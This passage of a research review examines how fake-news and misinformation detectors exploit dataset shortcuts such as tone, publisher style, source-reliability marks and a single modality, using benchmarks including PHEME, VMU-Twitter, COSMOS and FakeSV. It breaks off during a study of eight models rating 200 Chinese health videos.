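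In the first experiment, the team used software to sort items by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity. They then split each dataset so that the link between a feature and the label reversed between training and testing. For example, if all the true items in training were positive in tone and all the false ones negative, the true items in the test would be negative and the false ones positive. A detector that had learned to judge by tone would get nearly everything wrong. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random selection of the same size.

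On PHEME, a dataset of rumours on Twitter, reversing the perplexity link lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 82.5% to 42.1%, and reversing the topic link lowered it from 79.7% to 64.1%. On other datasets, accuracy barely changed. On AntiVax, which contains tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, reversing the perplexity link lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by about five points.

Many of the test sets are very small. Of the 64 combinations of dataset and feature, 20 have fewer than 20 test items, and two have only two. One of these is the style test for COCO, a set of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, where DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% because it classified one more tweet correctly. The researchers acknowledge that chance may affect such results, and they ran each experiment five times. But they reported the best run instead of the average, so the repetition does not make the small tests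 more reliable.

The larger tests still support the main conclusion. Sixteen combinations have at least 50 test items. Reversing the link lowered DeBERTa's accuracy in 14 of them, by more than 15 points in ten cases, and left it unchanged in the other two.

### Rewritten text, and a remedy

In the second experiment, Wan and colleagues deliberately added the shortcut, using Llama 3 to rewrite both true and false items. In the general version, Llama 3 paraphrased a text, made it more convincing or expanded it into a news story. In the training data, the kind of rewriting depended on the label, so true items might all be paraphrases and false items all news stories. The team changed this pairing for the test and averaged the results over the different ways of assigning kinds of rewriting to labels.

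They also tried a remedy, which uses a language model to rewrite every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in testing. One version paraphrases the text, another summarises its facts and leaves out emotional language, and a third makes its tone neutral. Summaries worked best against the general rewriting. These are the average accuracies over the 16 datasets:

| Detector | Original text | General rewriting, link changed | With summaries |
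|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 52.6% | – |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 54.8% | – |
| BERT | 78.1% | 17.3% | 44.1% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 11.2% | 36.2% |
| CMTR | 76.9% | 22.9% | 47.3% |
| DISC | 78.4% | 14.9% | 44.2% |
| CATCH | 78.2% | 16.9% | 49.0% |

DeBERTa's 11.2% is far below the roughly 50% it could get by guessing. It had learned which kind of rewriting went with which label, and kept applying that rule after the link changed. But when the team rewrote the texts without tying the style to the label, accuracy changed only slightly.

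This experiment shows how readily detectors learn a shortcut, but not how common such shortcuts are in real datasets. The style of rewriting predicted every training label, as position did in the experiment with stars and moons. Some of the rewriting may also have changed the facts. Three people judged whether pairs of texts described the same fact, and about 91% of their answers matched the intended ones. But the researchers note that the news stories often contained many invented details.

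The two prompted models' scores hardly changed because nobody had trained these models on the misleading correlation. This makes them less vulnerable to this kind of shortcut, but they still aren't good detectors, since their original scores of 54% and 59% were only slightly better than guessing.

Paraphrasing more than doubled the accuracy of all five trained detectors and tripled DeBERTa's, but none got back to 50%. It worked better when the shortcut was the choice of simple or complex words, raising DeBERTa's accuracy from 6.4% to 56.9% and CATCH's from 16.1% to 67.7%.

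Rewriting can lower a detector's score when there is little to remove. In one test, Llama 3 imitated young or old authors, but human judges couldn't tell the results apart, and DeBERTa still scored 74.6%. Adding the summaries lowered its score to 69.5%, perhaps because they dropped or altered important details.

### Recognising the publisher

When a news dataset weakly labels articles according to their publisher, a detector can score well by recognising publishers' styles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this shortcut can raise a score.

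They trained RoBERTa on articles from NELA, a large news collection with such labels. When they split the articles at random, so that the same publishers appeared in training and testing, accuracy was 96.9%. When the test set contained only new publishers, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five runs, which varied widely. At least some of the first score therefore came from recognising publishers.

They also found that a model using only how often each word appeared in a post's title matched BERT on Fakeddit, scoring 86.9% against BERT's 86.4%. One of the most useful words was "psbattle", a tag that Reddit users put on posts in a photo-editing forum. Since Fakeddit labels each post by the forum it came from, the tag is almost equivalent to including the label in the text.

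Verhoeven and colleagues tried to limit this problem in their own collection by removing duplicates and hiding publishers' references to themselves. They trained DeBERTa and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. DeBERTa scored 0.48 on new articles from familiar publishers and 0.37 on articles from unfamiliar ones.

The loss seems to have been this small because the training data included many publishers. When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher for each type of source, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. The training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, so more text from the same few publishers does little to make up for having fewer publishers.

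Political leaning caused a larger problem. A detector trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers scored 0.56 on other articles from such publishers but 0.19 on articles from right-leaning ones. A detector trained on right-leaning and centrist publishers dropped from 0.49 to 0.30 when tested on left-leaning ones. New events mattered less. A detector trained without articles about COVID-19 scored 0.43 on familiar events and 0.46 on the pandemic, possibly because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else.

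Recognising individual publishers can't explain all of the detector's success. When the team trained the same model to name the publisher, it scored only 0.18 and mostly succeeded with the largest publishers. The detector may have learned features that many unreliable publishers share. It is hard to say whether those features have anything to do with truth, because the labels are rough. The researchers read 157 articles from a mix of sources and judged only 30 likely or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers labelled as questionable or conspiracy sources.

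Newer models that reason before answering did better on a sample of 28,000 articles. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52, against 0.41 for the trained detector. Its written reasoning often referred to the reputation of publishers and of people quoted in an article. Reputation is sensible to consider, but relying on it can also replace reading the evidence.

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each marked as coming from a source of high or low reliability. They then swapped the reliability marks and left the evidence unchanged. The swap changed between 4% and 23% of the confident verdicts from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For Veri-R1, a model trained specifically for fact-checking, the figure reached 50% in one setting.

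Not all of these changes are mistakes. Most were moves to or from "not enough information", and a careful reader might also withhold judgment when the only sources are poor. A switch from "supports" to "refutes" is much harder to defend when every source has lost its high rating and the text is the same. Switches between these two verdicts made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main experiment.

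Further training can strengthen the habit. The larger Qwen3 model changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts before Su and colleagues trained it for fact-checking and 15.0% afterwards. Every training claim with a low-reliability source happened to have the label "refutes", so the model could learn to use the mark as a clue to the label.

The remedy is to train on two versions of each claim that have different reliability marks but the same correct answer. It resembles FEVER's symmetric test, which keeps a claim's wording the same and changes the correct answer. This training reduced the smaller model's verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, with no loss of accuracy, but had no detectable effect on the larger model.

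## Two image-text benchmarks where one half is enough

Detectors could often do without the evidence in FEVER, and a detector tested on text and images might likewise need only one of the two. In 2023, Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this problem in two benchmarks often used to test detectors on posts with pictures, then proposed VERITE as a replacement. On VMU-Twitter, a detector that used only images beat similar detectors that also used the text. On COSMOS, the best detector used only text.

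### How VMU-Twitter got its labels

VMU-Twitter comes from a research competition, which its organisers, Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, describe in *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (2016). They count a post as fake if its image or video does not represent the event it refers to, and as real if it does. One fake post used a genuine photograph of two Vietnamese children as a picture of the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Another showed sharks spliced into a photograph from Hurricane Sandy. The organisers left out posts that shared a misleading picture to debunk it or joke about it.

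By this definition, a detector should need both the image and the text, since the photograph of the children misleads only when the text mentions Nepal. But *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter* (Boididou, Middleton and colleagues, 2017) explains that volunteers and paid workers suggested images, and that each tweet's label came from news reports or debunking articles about the image it shared. Almost all tweets with the same image or video therefore have the same label, whatever their wording.

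The dataset also has very few images. By the audit's count, the training set has 16,440 tweets but only 410 images, about 40 tweets per image, and the test set has 1,090 tweets and 104 images. Nearly two-thirds of the posts the organisers released for training are about Hurricane Sandy, and a single item about a Syrian boy appears in 1,786 posts. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) lists 514 images for VMU-Twitter and 7,606 for a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo, even though the Weibo dataset has fewer posts. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) called VMU-Twitter too small to train its model because so many images were duplicates.

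### Images alone on VMU-Twitter

The audit's detector starts with CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with descriptions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of 768 numbers. A small Transformer, a type of neural network, then learns to predict the label from these numbers.

The team combined the two lists in two ways. In the "attention" version, the Transformer receives the image and the caption as separate inputs and learns how much weight to give each based on the other. In the "joined" version, it receives both joined into one long list. The text-only and image-only detectors each receive a single list of 768 numbers.

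| Input | Accuracy, earlier studies' procedure | Accuracy, corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.7% | – |
| Image only | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Both, joined | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| Both, with attention | 79.7% | 76.7% |

The code of earlier studies suggested that they had used the test set to choose their detectors' settings, which tends to inflate scores. The audit's team first did the same so that its results would be comparable, then repeated the experiment with a corrected procedure that set aside a tenth of the training tweets for choosing settings. All three scores fell, but the image-only detector stayed ahead. The best earlier detector that used both images and text had scored 83.1%, slightly below the image-only result, but the comparison is loose because that detector processed images and text with different models.

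The image-only detector's lead of 3.2 points amounts to about 35 test tweets, roughly the number that three test images account for on average. The detector assigns the same label to every tweet with the same picture, so getting a few pictures right by chance could explain the lead. It is safer to conclude that adding the text didn't help than that it did harm.

The team also tested the attention version on one picture paired with its own tweet and then with tweets from two other pictures. The model predicted "true" for all three pairs. This is only one example, but it is consistent with a detector that has learned to ignore the text.

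### Why the words added so little

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest two causes. Many of the images are edited or digitally created, so the falsehood is in the picture and the tweet only repeats it. There are also far more texts than images, so a detector gains little from learning to use the text. If 40 tweets share a picture and a label, a detector can classify all 40 correctly by memorizing the label for that picture.

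*Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023) notes, however, that the tweets in the test set concern different events, so remembering pictures should help little there. An image-only detector that scores over 80% on the test set has probably learned something more general, such as what edited pictures tend to look like. Repetition may explain why the detectors that had the text used it so poorly.

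The text may also have misled them. Boididou and colleagues found that word frequencies worked very well as clues when the training and test tweets were about the same events, but very badly on a new event. Of the 17 training events, 12 have only fake posts, so a detector could learn to associate a missing airliner or the Sochi Olympics with "fake", which would not help with a later story.

The audit did not test these explanations separately. Training on one tweet per picture would show how much the repetition matters, but would leave only 410 training examples.

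### COSMOS and its missing caption

*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) aimed to detect genuine photographs that people reuse with a false story. Each test item had one image and two captions, and the label recorded whether the captions conflicted, meaning that they described the same thing in the picture but linked it to different events. The label did not record which caption was false, or whether both were. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (2022), which describes a competition based on COSMOS, repeats that a "not out of context" label does not indicate whether the captions are true. The competition had a separate task for judging single captions.

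The COSMOS team gathered about 200,000 images and 450,000 captions for training, mostly from news websites, and used reverse image search to find other captions for the same images. It did not label this data. For testing, the team took 1,700 images from news sites and from Snopes, an American fact-checking website, where it copied the text under the heading "Claim". It labelled these items by hand, taking about 45 seconds for each.

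Even in this form, a language model that only compared the captions reached 77%. The team's detector, which checked both whether the captions meant different things and whether they referred to the same part of the image, reached 85%.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues then pointed out in *Synthetic Misinformers* (2023) that the extra caption revealed which items were misleading. In those items, it either described the picture correctly or explained why the other caption was false. For example, "Trampoline Bridge across the Seine, Paris" came with a caption explaining that the bridge was a concept design for an architecture competition. People who see a misleading post don't usually see the correction alongside it.

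The team therefore dropped the extra caption, which left 850 misleading pairs from Snopes and 850 true pairs from news outlets. The best detector that used both image and text scored 58.1%, when guessing would score 50%, and it caught 41.9% of the misleading pairs. A text-only detector scored 59.1%.

Dropping the caption made the test more realistic, but the labels now indicate whether a single caption is true of its image, and they match the source of each pair exactly. If Snopes claims and newspaper captions read differently, a detector can do well by telling the two sources apart.

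### Text alone on COSMOS

The later audit used this single-caption version. The team trained its detectors on nine other datasets and tested them on COSMOS. These are the results for six of the nine:

| Training set | Its misleading pairs | Text only | Image only | Both, joined | Both, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSt | True captions and photographs, mismatched at random within a topic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
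| NC-t2t | True captions with photographs from similar stories | 50.0% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| MEIR | Names swapped between related captions | 51.9% | 50.7% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| R-NESt | Names swapped at random within a topic | 59.5% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Fakeddit | Reddit posts | 61.7% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| CHASMA-D | News photographs with misleading Reddit captions | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% | 61.8% |

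The text-only detector trained on CHASMA-D did best, at 72.6%. Adding the image lowered the score to 66.9% in the joined version and 61.8% in the attention version, which even the image-only detector beat.

Detectors trained on RSt, NC-t2t or MEIR all stayed close to chance, and text had no advantage. The bias therefore depends on the training data as well as on the benchmark. The misleading pairs in RSt and NC-t2t use genuine news captions, so a detector cannot learn from their wording to recognise false ones. Text had an advantage only when people had written the misleading captions or software had altered them.

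The sources of the captions probably explain the 72.6%. In CHASMA-D, the true captions come from newspapers and broadcasters and the misleading ones from Reddit. A detector can learn to recognise the style of a news caption, which would also help it on COSMOS, where only the true captions come from news outlets. The audit did not test this directly. Rewriting both kinds of caption in the same style and measuring how far the score falls would be one way to test it.

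The detectors could benefit from images. On test items from CHASMA-D itself, text alone scored 86.9%, and both versions with the image scored about 94%. But software created that dataset's misleading items by pairing captions with images that don't belong to them. A detector may have learned to spot these artificial mismatches, which is of little use on real Snopes cases. If so, text alone won on COSMOS partly because training taught the detectors to use images in the wrong way, and the result does not show that the images in COSMOS contain nothing useful.

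### Putting a number on unimodal bias

The audit measures unimodal bias in two ways. The simpler one is the relative change in accuracy when a detector gets both inputs instead of one:

relative change = (accuracy with both − accuracy with one) / accuracy with one × 100%

A negative change means the extra input lowered the score. For the joined version on VMU-Twitter, the change from images alone is (80.5 − 83.7) / 83.7, or −3.8%. For the joined version trained on CHASMA-D and tested on COSMOS, the change from text alone is (66.9 − 72.6) / 72.6, or −7.9%.

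The other measure is Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two averages with how widely the scores vary:

d = (average accuracy with one − average accuracy with both) / pooled standard deviation

Across all nine training sets, the text-only detector averaged 57.3% on COSMOS, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The joined version averaged 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The effect size d is the difference between these averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and here a positive value indicates unimodal bias. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances, √((8.7² + 5.3²) / 2), or about 7.2, so d is 1.8 / 7.2 = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The attention version gives 0.41. VMU-Twitter has no value for d because the team used only one training set for it.

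Relative change is calculated from zero, although a detector can score 50% on COSMOS by guessing. The joined CHASMA-D detector scored 16.9 points above that level, a quarter less than the text-only detector's 22.6.

Averages can also hide the pattern. Over the nine training sets, the mean relative change for the joined version is only −2.3%, because large losses on some sets offset gains on others. One of those gains, of 11%, is a rise from 47.4% with text only, slightly worse than guessing, to 52.6% with both inputs. Cohen's d also depends on the choice of training sets. The spread in its denominator comes from using very different sets, so adding or removing a few would change d even if the benchmark stayed the same.

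### Asymmetric misinformation in COSMOS

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute part of the bias in both benchmarks to asymmetric misinformation, in which either the image or the text contains the falsehood and the other only accompanies it. They distinguish associative imagery, where a false claim comes with a loosely related picture, from reinforcing captions, where a manipulated picture comes with text that supports it.

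A miscaptioned image does not count as asymmetric, even though its falsehood is in the words, because those words misdescribe the picture. One example is a 2015 photograph of litter at the Glastonbury festival whose caption places it after a speech by Greta Thunberg in 2022.

The team checked a random sample of 200 COSMOS pairs using Snopes's own ratings. It classed 48% as asymmetric (41% with associative imagery and 7% with reinforcing captions) and the other 52% as miscaptioned images. These shares add up to 100% without any true pairs, so they evidently describe the misleading half of the benchmark. With a sample of this size, the real share of asymmetric pairs could easily be from about 41% to 55%.

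That is a large share, but it doesn't by itself explain the text-only scores. The text-only detector had no search engine or evidence to check claims against, so it may have classified them by their style, whether or not their pictures mattered. Scoring it separately on the asymmetric and the miscaptioned pairs would help to settle this. If it did equally well on both, the incidental pictures would be a poor explanation.

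Annotators judging items by their text cannot explain the bias in both benchmarks either, because VMU-Twitter is biased towards images and COSMOS towards text. The VMU-Twitter labels came from articles about the images. The original COSMOS annotators could often have answered their question from the two captions alone, and the paper does not report how much they used the image. But the labels in the single-caption version match the source of each pair, so they depend mainly on Snopes's research and the reliability of the news outlets.

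### Should a benchmark include false claims with incidental pictures?

Many real misleading posts consist of a false claim and a picture that adds little information, so a benchmark without them would give an incomplete view of what people see online. *MMFakeBench* (2024) includes rumours with supporting images for this reason. *MMMMM* found that vaccine misinformation on X is especially likely to use pictures from news outlets to look credible. A platform that wants to limit harm has good reason to catch these posts, whether or not the detector needs the picture to do so.

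This is a good argument for keeping such items, but not for combining them with the others in a single score. A detector could catch every false claim with an incidental picture and still miss every miscaptioned photograph. In a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would find half of the misleading posts, and readers could not tell from its overall score which half. MMFakeBench sorts its items by whether the falsehood is in the text, the image or the combination, so each type can be scored separately. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest dividing the work of detection in a similar way. Software could first identify asymmetric items and send them to a text or image detector, and a detector that compares text and image would handle the rest.

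Realism also does not justify a difference in style. The claim at the top of a Snopes article is usually the site's own summary, and may read very differently from the post people shared. A detector that learned to recognise such summaries would be of little use on social media, even if half of all misleading posts there had incidental pictures.

Researchers kept using both benchmarks after the audit. *MDF* (2024) tests a new detector on VMU-Twitter, and *Fact-Checking at Scale* (2025) uses COSMOS. The latter describes the COSMOS labels as judgements about a single image and caption, although the original annotators compared two captions. A lack of alternatives may partly explain the continued use of VMU-Twitter. *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no other public fake-news dataset had both the images and the text of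 tweets in English.

On newer benchmarks, detectors seem to benefit from using both inputs. In the modality-drop tests by Sharma and Patil, removing the images from MMFakeBench lowered accuracy by 10.0 points, and removing the text lowered it by 5.3. On VLDBench, which pairs news articles with images, the losses were 14.2 and 3.5 points. But the detectors received at most the first 64 tokens of each text, roughly 50 words, so the small loss from removing VLDBench's text may be partly due to this limit.

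## FakeSV: short videos labelled with the help of on-screen text

There is little record of what the annotators of VMU-Twitter and COSMOS looked at. Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *FakeSV*, describe their dataset of Chinese short videos in much more detail, including what the annotation tool displayed and why. They count a video as fake if its content and title together describe news that is verifiably false. In one example, someone had doctored the frames of a clip of the French president. In another, the title linked footage that was several years old to COVID-19 patients. A detector that doesn't use the footage should struggle with both.

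### From debunking articles to labels

To find videos, the FakeSV team collected 99,970 articles that Chinese fact-checking sites had published between 2011 and early 2022, and kept those containing the word "video". Software extracted the sentence describing each rumour and removed duplicates. The researchers reworded the results in more general terms to produce 854 search queries, such as "A cabbage sells for 38.60 RMB", and ran them on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Kuaishou, another short-video platform. This method favours videos whose titles resemble the written rumour, so videos that spread the same falsehood through their footage, under a vague title, were probably less likely to turn up.

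Searching for a rumour also brings up accurate reports and videos that debunk it. Nine postgraduates therefore sorted 11,603 videos, all shorter than five minutes, into fake, real, debunking and other. They could label a video fake only if a debunking article had refuted its claim, and real only if they found an official report of the same news. After balancing the classes, the team had 1,827 fake, 1,827 real and 1,884 debunking videos about 738 events. The detectors learn to separate the fake videos from the real ones.

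The annotation tool supplied software-extracted on-screen text from each video, such as subtitles and captions. Qi and colleagues added this text to reduce the workload, because they believed the key evidence is always in the text. They also tried speech recognition, but it worked poorly with noise, music and dialect, so the annotators got no transcript. To show that this did little harm, they report that 90% of videos needed the on-screen text for a judgement and only 2% also needed the speech.

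The text was not necessarily enough for 90% of the videos, because an annotator might need a subtitle to find out what a video claims and then the footage to see whether the claim is true. The researchers give no figure for how many videos needed the footage. But with the words already extracted and a debunking article to compare them with, an annotator could have labelled many videos without watching them.

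### How long the annotators had

The annotation took about 85 hours. Qi and colleagues do not specify whether this is the total for all nine annotators or the time each of them spent, and the two readings give very different results:

- If it is the total, 85 × 3,600 / 11,603 gives about 26 seconds per video.
- If it is each annotator's time, 9 × 85 × 3,600 / 11,603 gives about 237 seconds, or four minutes.

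The fake and real videos in the dataset last 40 seconds on average. An annotator could not have watched a typical one to the end in 26 seconds at normal speed, let alone looked for a news report. Four minutes would often be enough to do both.

A later dataset makes the shorter time more likely. In *FakingRecipe*, Bu, Qi and colleagues (2024) built FakeTT, an English counterpart of FakeSV, by a similar method. They searched TikTok for 365 false stories from Snopes and found 8,982 videos. Eleven annotators spent about six hours each, or 66 hours in all, which again comes to 26 seconds per video. At least two people judged each video, so each had about 13 seconds on average. The videos in the finished dataset last 48 seconds on average.

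These averages include videos that an annotator could reject at a glance, so relevant ones may have received much more time. But if 85 hours is the total for FakeSV, the 5,538 videos in the final dataset received at most an average of 55 seconds each. The same calculation for FakeTT, using the 2,203 videos labelled fake or real, gives each annotator about 54 seconds per video, which is barely longer than a typical video lasts.

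### What the safeguards can establish

FakeSV has better safeguards than many datasets. The annotators received written guidelines and sample videos, and took part in a pilot test. They needed outside evidence for both kinds of label. Two of the researchers then rechecked the labels and dropped disputed videos.

In the pilot test, the annotators' agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

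kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0.89 means that the annotators achieved 89% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. For FakeTT, the figure was 0.827. Both are high, but high agreement doesn't rule out a habit that the annotators share. Two people who compare the same subtitle with the same debunking article will usually agree, even if neither watches the footage. Double-checking has the same limit if the checker also relies on the text.

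Labels based on reading could still be right, as when a video repeats a rumour that a fact-checker has refuted. The "real" labels are more prone to error, because a news report can confirm that an event happened without confirming that the footage shows it. *FakeSV-VLM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a FakeTT video about White Island's December 2019 eruption that used footage of a different eruption. FakeTT correctly labels it as fake, but an annotator who only compared the title with the news would have called it real.

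### What the detectors learned

Qi and colleagues split FakeSV into five parts and tested each detector on each part after training it on the other four. They kept videos about the same event in the same part, so a detector could not score well just by memorising a rumour from training. Their own detector, SV-FEND, combines the title, on-screen text, frames, motion, sound, comments and information about the publisher. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across the five tests where the researchers report it. Guessing would score about 50%.

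| Input | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Title and on-screen text | 76.8% | 3.3 points |
| Objects in still frames, the best visual input | 70.7% | 2.8 points |
| Motion in short clips | 69.1% | 1.7 points |
| Sound | 66.8% | 1.1 points |
| Everything | 79.3% | 2.8 points |
| Everything except visuals | 78.0% | – |
| Everything except text | 75.4% | – |
| Only comments and publisher information | 74.9% | – |

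The text-only detector nearly matched the one that used all the inputs, but it fell short, so this is not quite unimodal bias. Text alone scored 26.8 points above guessing, about nine-tenths of the full detector's 29.3. Removing the visuals lowered the score by only 1.3 points, less than half the standard deviation, while removing the text lowered it by 3.9. The small drops also show that the inputs overlap, because the detector can recover much of the lost information from the inputs that remain.

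The spread makes the smaller differences uncertain. If some test parts are harder than others, all the detectors' scores may rise and fall together, and even a small lead could be consistent across parts. Checking this would require scores for each part, not just the published averages. The text-only detector's 6.1-point lead over the best visual one is harder to attribute to chance.

Keeping events separate seems to have lowered SV-FEND's accuracy. It rose to 81.1% when the team split the videos by date instead, which allowed old rumours to appear in both the training and test sets.

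### Titles, publishers and production style

One possible explanation for the text-only score is that fake and real videos have differently worded titles. Fake videos have shorter titles than real ones, and more of them have no title. Their titles often include the word "video" and use more emotional and conversational language. Real videos' titles use more journalistic language and are more often about accidents and disasters. Qi and colleagues found similar differences in the on-screen text, which averages 211 characters, compared with 33 for the title.

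These differences probably depend largely on who posts the videos. Most publishers of real videos have verified accounts, while most publishers of fake ones do not. A detector that recognises professional writing can therefore do well without checking any claim, much as the detectors trained on news articles did by recognising publishers. In the last row of the table, SV-FEND still reached 74.9% without the video, title or on-screen text, using only the comments and the publisher's description of itself. Some comments are useful evidence, since 18% of fake videos attract comments expressing doubt, such as "Fake!", compared with 4% of real videos. But comments alone scored only about 64%, so the publisher's description probably contributed substantially.

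The pictures contain similar clues. Qi and colleagues found that fake videos have poorer image quality. Bu and colleagues found that real videos use more colours in their on-screen text and change that text more dynamically, which the researchers attribute partly to professional training. A detector can learn these differences from the frames without interpreting what the footage shows. A good score from pictures alone is therefore no better evidence that a detector checks whether a video is true than a good score from text.

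Other visual signals are more closely related to whether a video is true. Bu and colleagues used CLIP to compare each video's text with its frames, and found a weaker match in fake videos than in real ones in both FakeSV and FakeTT. People who invent a story seldom have footage of it, so they have to borrow some. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in both datasets in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, but their detector learned how to measure agreement while training on the labels. Bu and colleagues' result is more independent of the labels because CLIP was not trained on them.

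### Did the annotators' reading cause the reliance on text?

Giving annotators the extracted text may have contributed to the text-only score, but this is an inference. Qi and colleagues did not record what each annotator looked at, or compare these labels with labels from people who had watched the videos without the extracted text. The score could have been just as high even if the annotators had watched every video in full.

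The falsehood may often actually be in the words. Professional publishers also write differently from other users, whatever the annotators did. The choice of models may also have given text an advantage, because BERT had learned from a huge amount of writing, while the visual models had learned from tasks such as recognising objects and sports, which are far from checking news.

A detector that sees only the pictures is also scored unfairly when a genuine clip has a false title. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) notes that removing a modality can change whether the remaining content is true. Footage of a police drill becomes misinformation when its title calls it a real emergency. Without the title, nothing about the footage is false, but it keeps its "fake" label, so the answer "real" counts as wrong.

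Researchers could measure the annotators' influence by having new annotators watch a sample of FakeSV videos in full before reading the extracted text, then checking which labels change. If few changed, the original annotators' reading of the text would be a poor explanation for the detectors' results. If many changed, especially from real to fake, some of the text-only detector's apparent success would come from reproducing the original annotators' mistakes.

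### Newer tests on FakeSV and FakeTT

Text has continued to outperform images in newer comparisons. *Consistency-aware Fake Videos Detection on Short Video Platforms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT on text and ViT, a newer image model, on video frames. *FakeSV-VLM* and *CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison.

| Study | Dataset | Text only | Frames only | Full detector |
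|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, April 2025 | FakeSV | 79.5% | 70.2% | 85.8% |
| | FakeTT | 70.3% | 64.5% | 81.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | FakeSV | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90.2% |
| | FakeTT | 70.9% | 64.9% | 89.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | FakeSV | 76.9% | 71.2% | 88.0% |
| | FakeTT | 71.2% | 65.6% | 86.7% |

The two 2025 studies gave BERT a description of the news event as well as the video's own text. They also split the videos by date, so a long-running rumour can appear in both the training and test sets. Yang and colleagues used only the title, and they report that no event appeared in both sets. Text still led by 5.7 points on both datasets. But their scores for two older detectors are identical to those Bu and colleagues published for a split by date, so some of their comparisons may be between results from different kinds of split.

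The accuracy figures for FakeTT overstate how well the detectors work. In the 2025 studies' test set, 200 of the 299 videos are real, so always answering "real" would score 66.9%. Both frame-only detectors scored below that, and the text-only detectors scored about four points above it. The detectors had still learned something, because their macro-F1 was between about 63 and 69, while always answering "real" would give 40.

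The full detectors now score 6 to 18 points higher than text alone, compared with 2.5 points in the original FakeSV experiment. This suggests that the newer detectors make better use of the videos, but the comparison also favours detectors built on stronger models. *FakeSV-VLM*, for example, builds on an eight-billion-parameter model that contains far more knowledge about the world than BERT. Giving that model only the text would show how much of the improvement comes from the pictures.

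BERT probably does well on FakeSV because it learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as the style of professional titles, or memorised recurring rumours. In the 2025 studies, it scored 78% to 80% after training on FakeSV. Bu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the titles and on-screen text without training it on the dataset, and it scored 67.4%, although it contains much more factual knowledge than BERT. This suggests that factual knowledge is not the main source of BERT's success, though GPT-4's lower score may also reflect gaps in its knowledge of Chinese local news.

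How much the text matters also depends on the kind of fake. On a dataset that includes generated news videos, the detector in *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (2026) scored 81.2% with the text masked and 47.3% with the frames masked.

The *FakeSV-VLM* team also sorted 100 FakeTT test videos by hand, according to where the falsehood lay. Of the 44 fake videos, 17 were false only in the visuals, 17 only in the text and 10 in both. By this count, even a perfect check of the text would find nothing false in more than a third of the fakes. The sample is small and the categories are the researchers' own, but the result is good evidence that checking the text is not enough for FakeTT.

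### What the footage can add

One of the videos that SV-FEND missed shows a police drill by West Lake in Hangzhou, but its title describes an emergency in which police are waiting for reinforcements. Yang and colleagues discuss similar footage from the same lake, with a title praising armed police for outsmarting a criminal. In that video, the frames that best match the title show the arrest, which makes the story look true. Less prominent frames show people filming at close range and barriers holding back onlookers, which suggest that the event was staged.

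Their detector deliberately keeps both the more and the less prominent frames. Adding the less prominent ones, along with a machine-written description of the selected frames, raised its estimated probability that the video was fake from 39% to 84%. The average benefit was much smaller. On FakeSV, the detector scored 0.6 points higher with frames chosen this way than with frames taken at regular intervals, a difference of about four test videos in a single run.

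Removing a written summary of the video caused the largest loss in their tests, 4.3 points on both datasets. An AI model had written the summary after seeing the footage, title and on-screen text, so removing it also removed some visual information that had been put into words. The loss is therefore not clear evidence that the detector relies on text rather than footage.

Closer viewing also has limits. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, someone changed a name or other detail in the story attached to a single shot of an explosion. Every frame fitted the false title, so neither a person nor a model could have corrected the error from the footage alone. The detector estimated only a 27% chance that the video was fake.

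### Eight models and 200 health videos

General-purpose models not trained on a dataset cannot have learned its annotators' habits. In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 100 false and 100 true videos about food, household products and health. They took the false claims from professional debunkers and the true ones from a Chinese rumour-checking site. They edited out advertisements and corrected the extracted text and speech by hand.

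Each model rated how likely a video was to be misinformation, from 1 (confident that it was factual) to 7 (confident that it was misinformation). With r as the rating, the score was:

- for a false video, (r − 4) / 3
- for a true video, (4 − r) / 3

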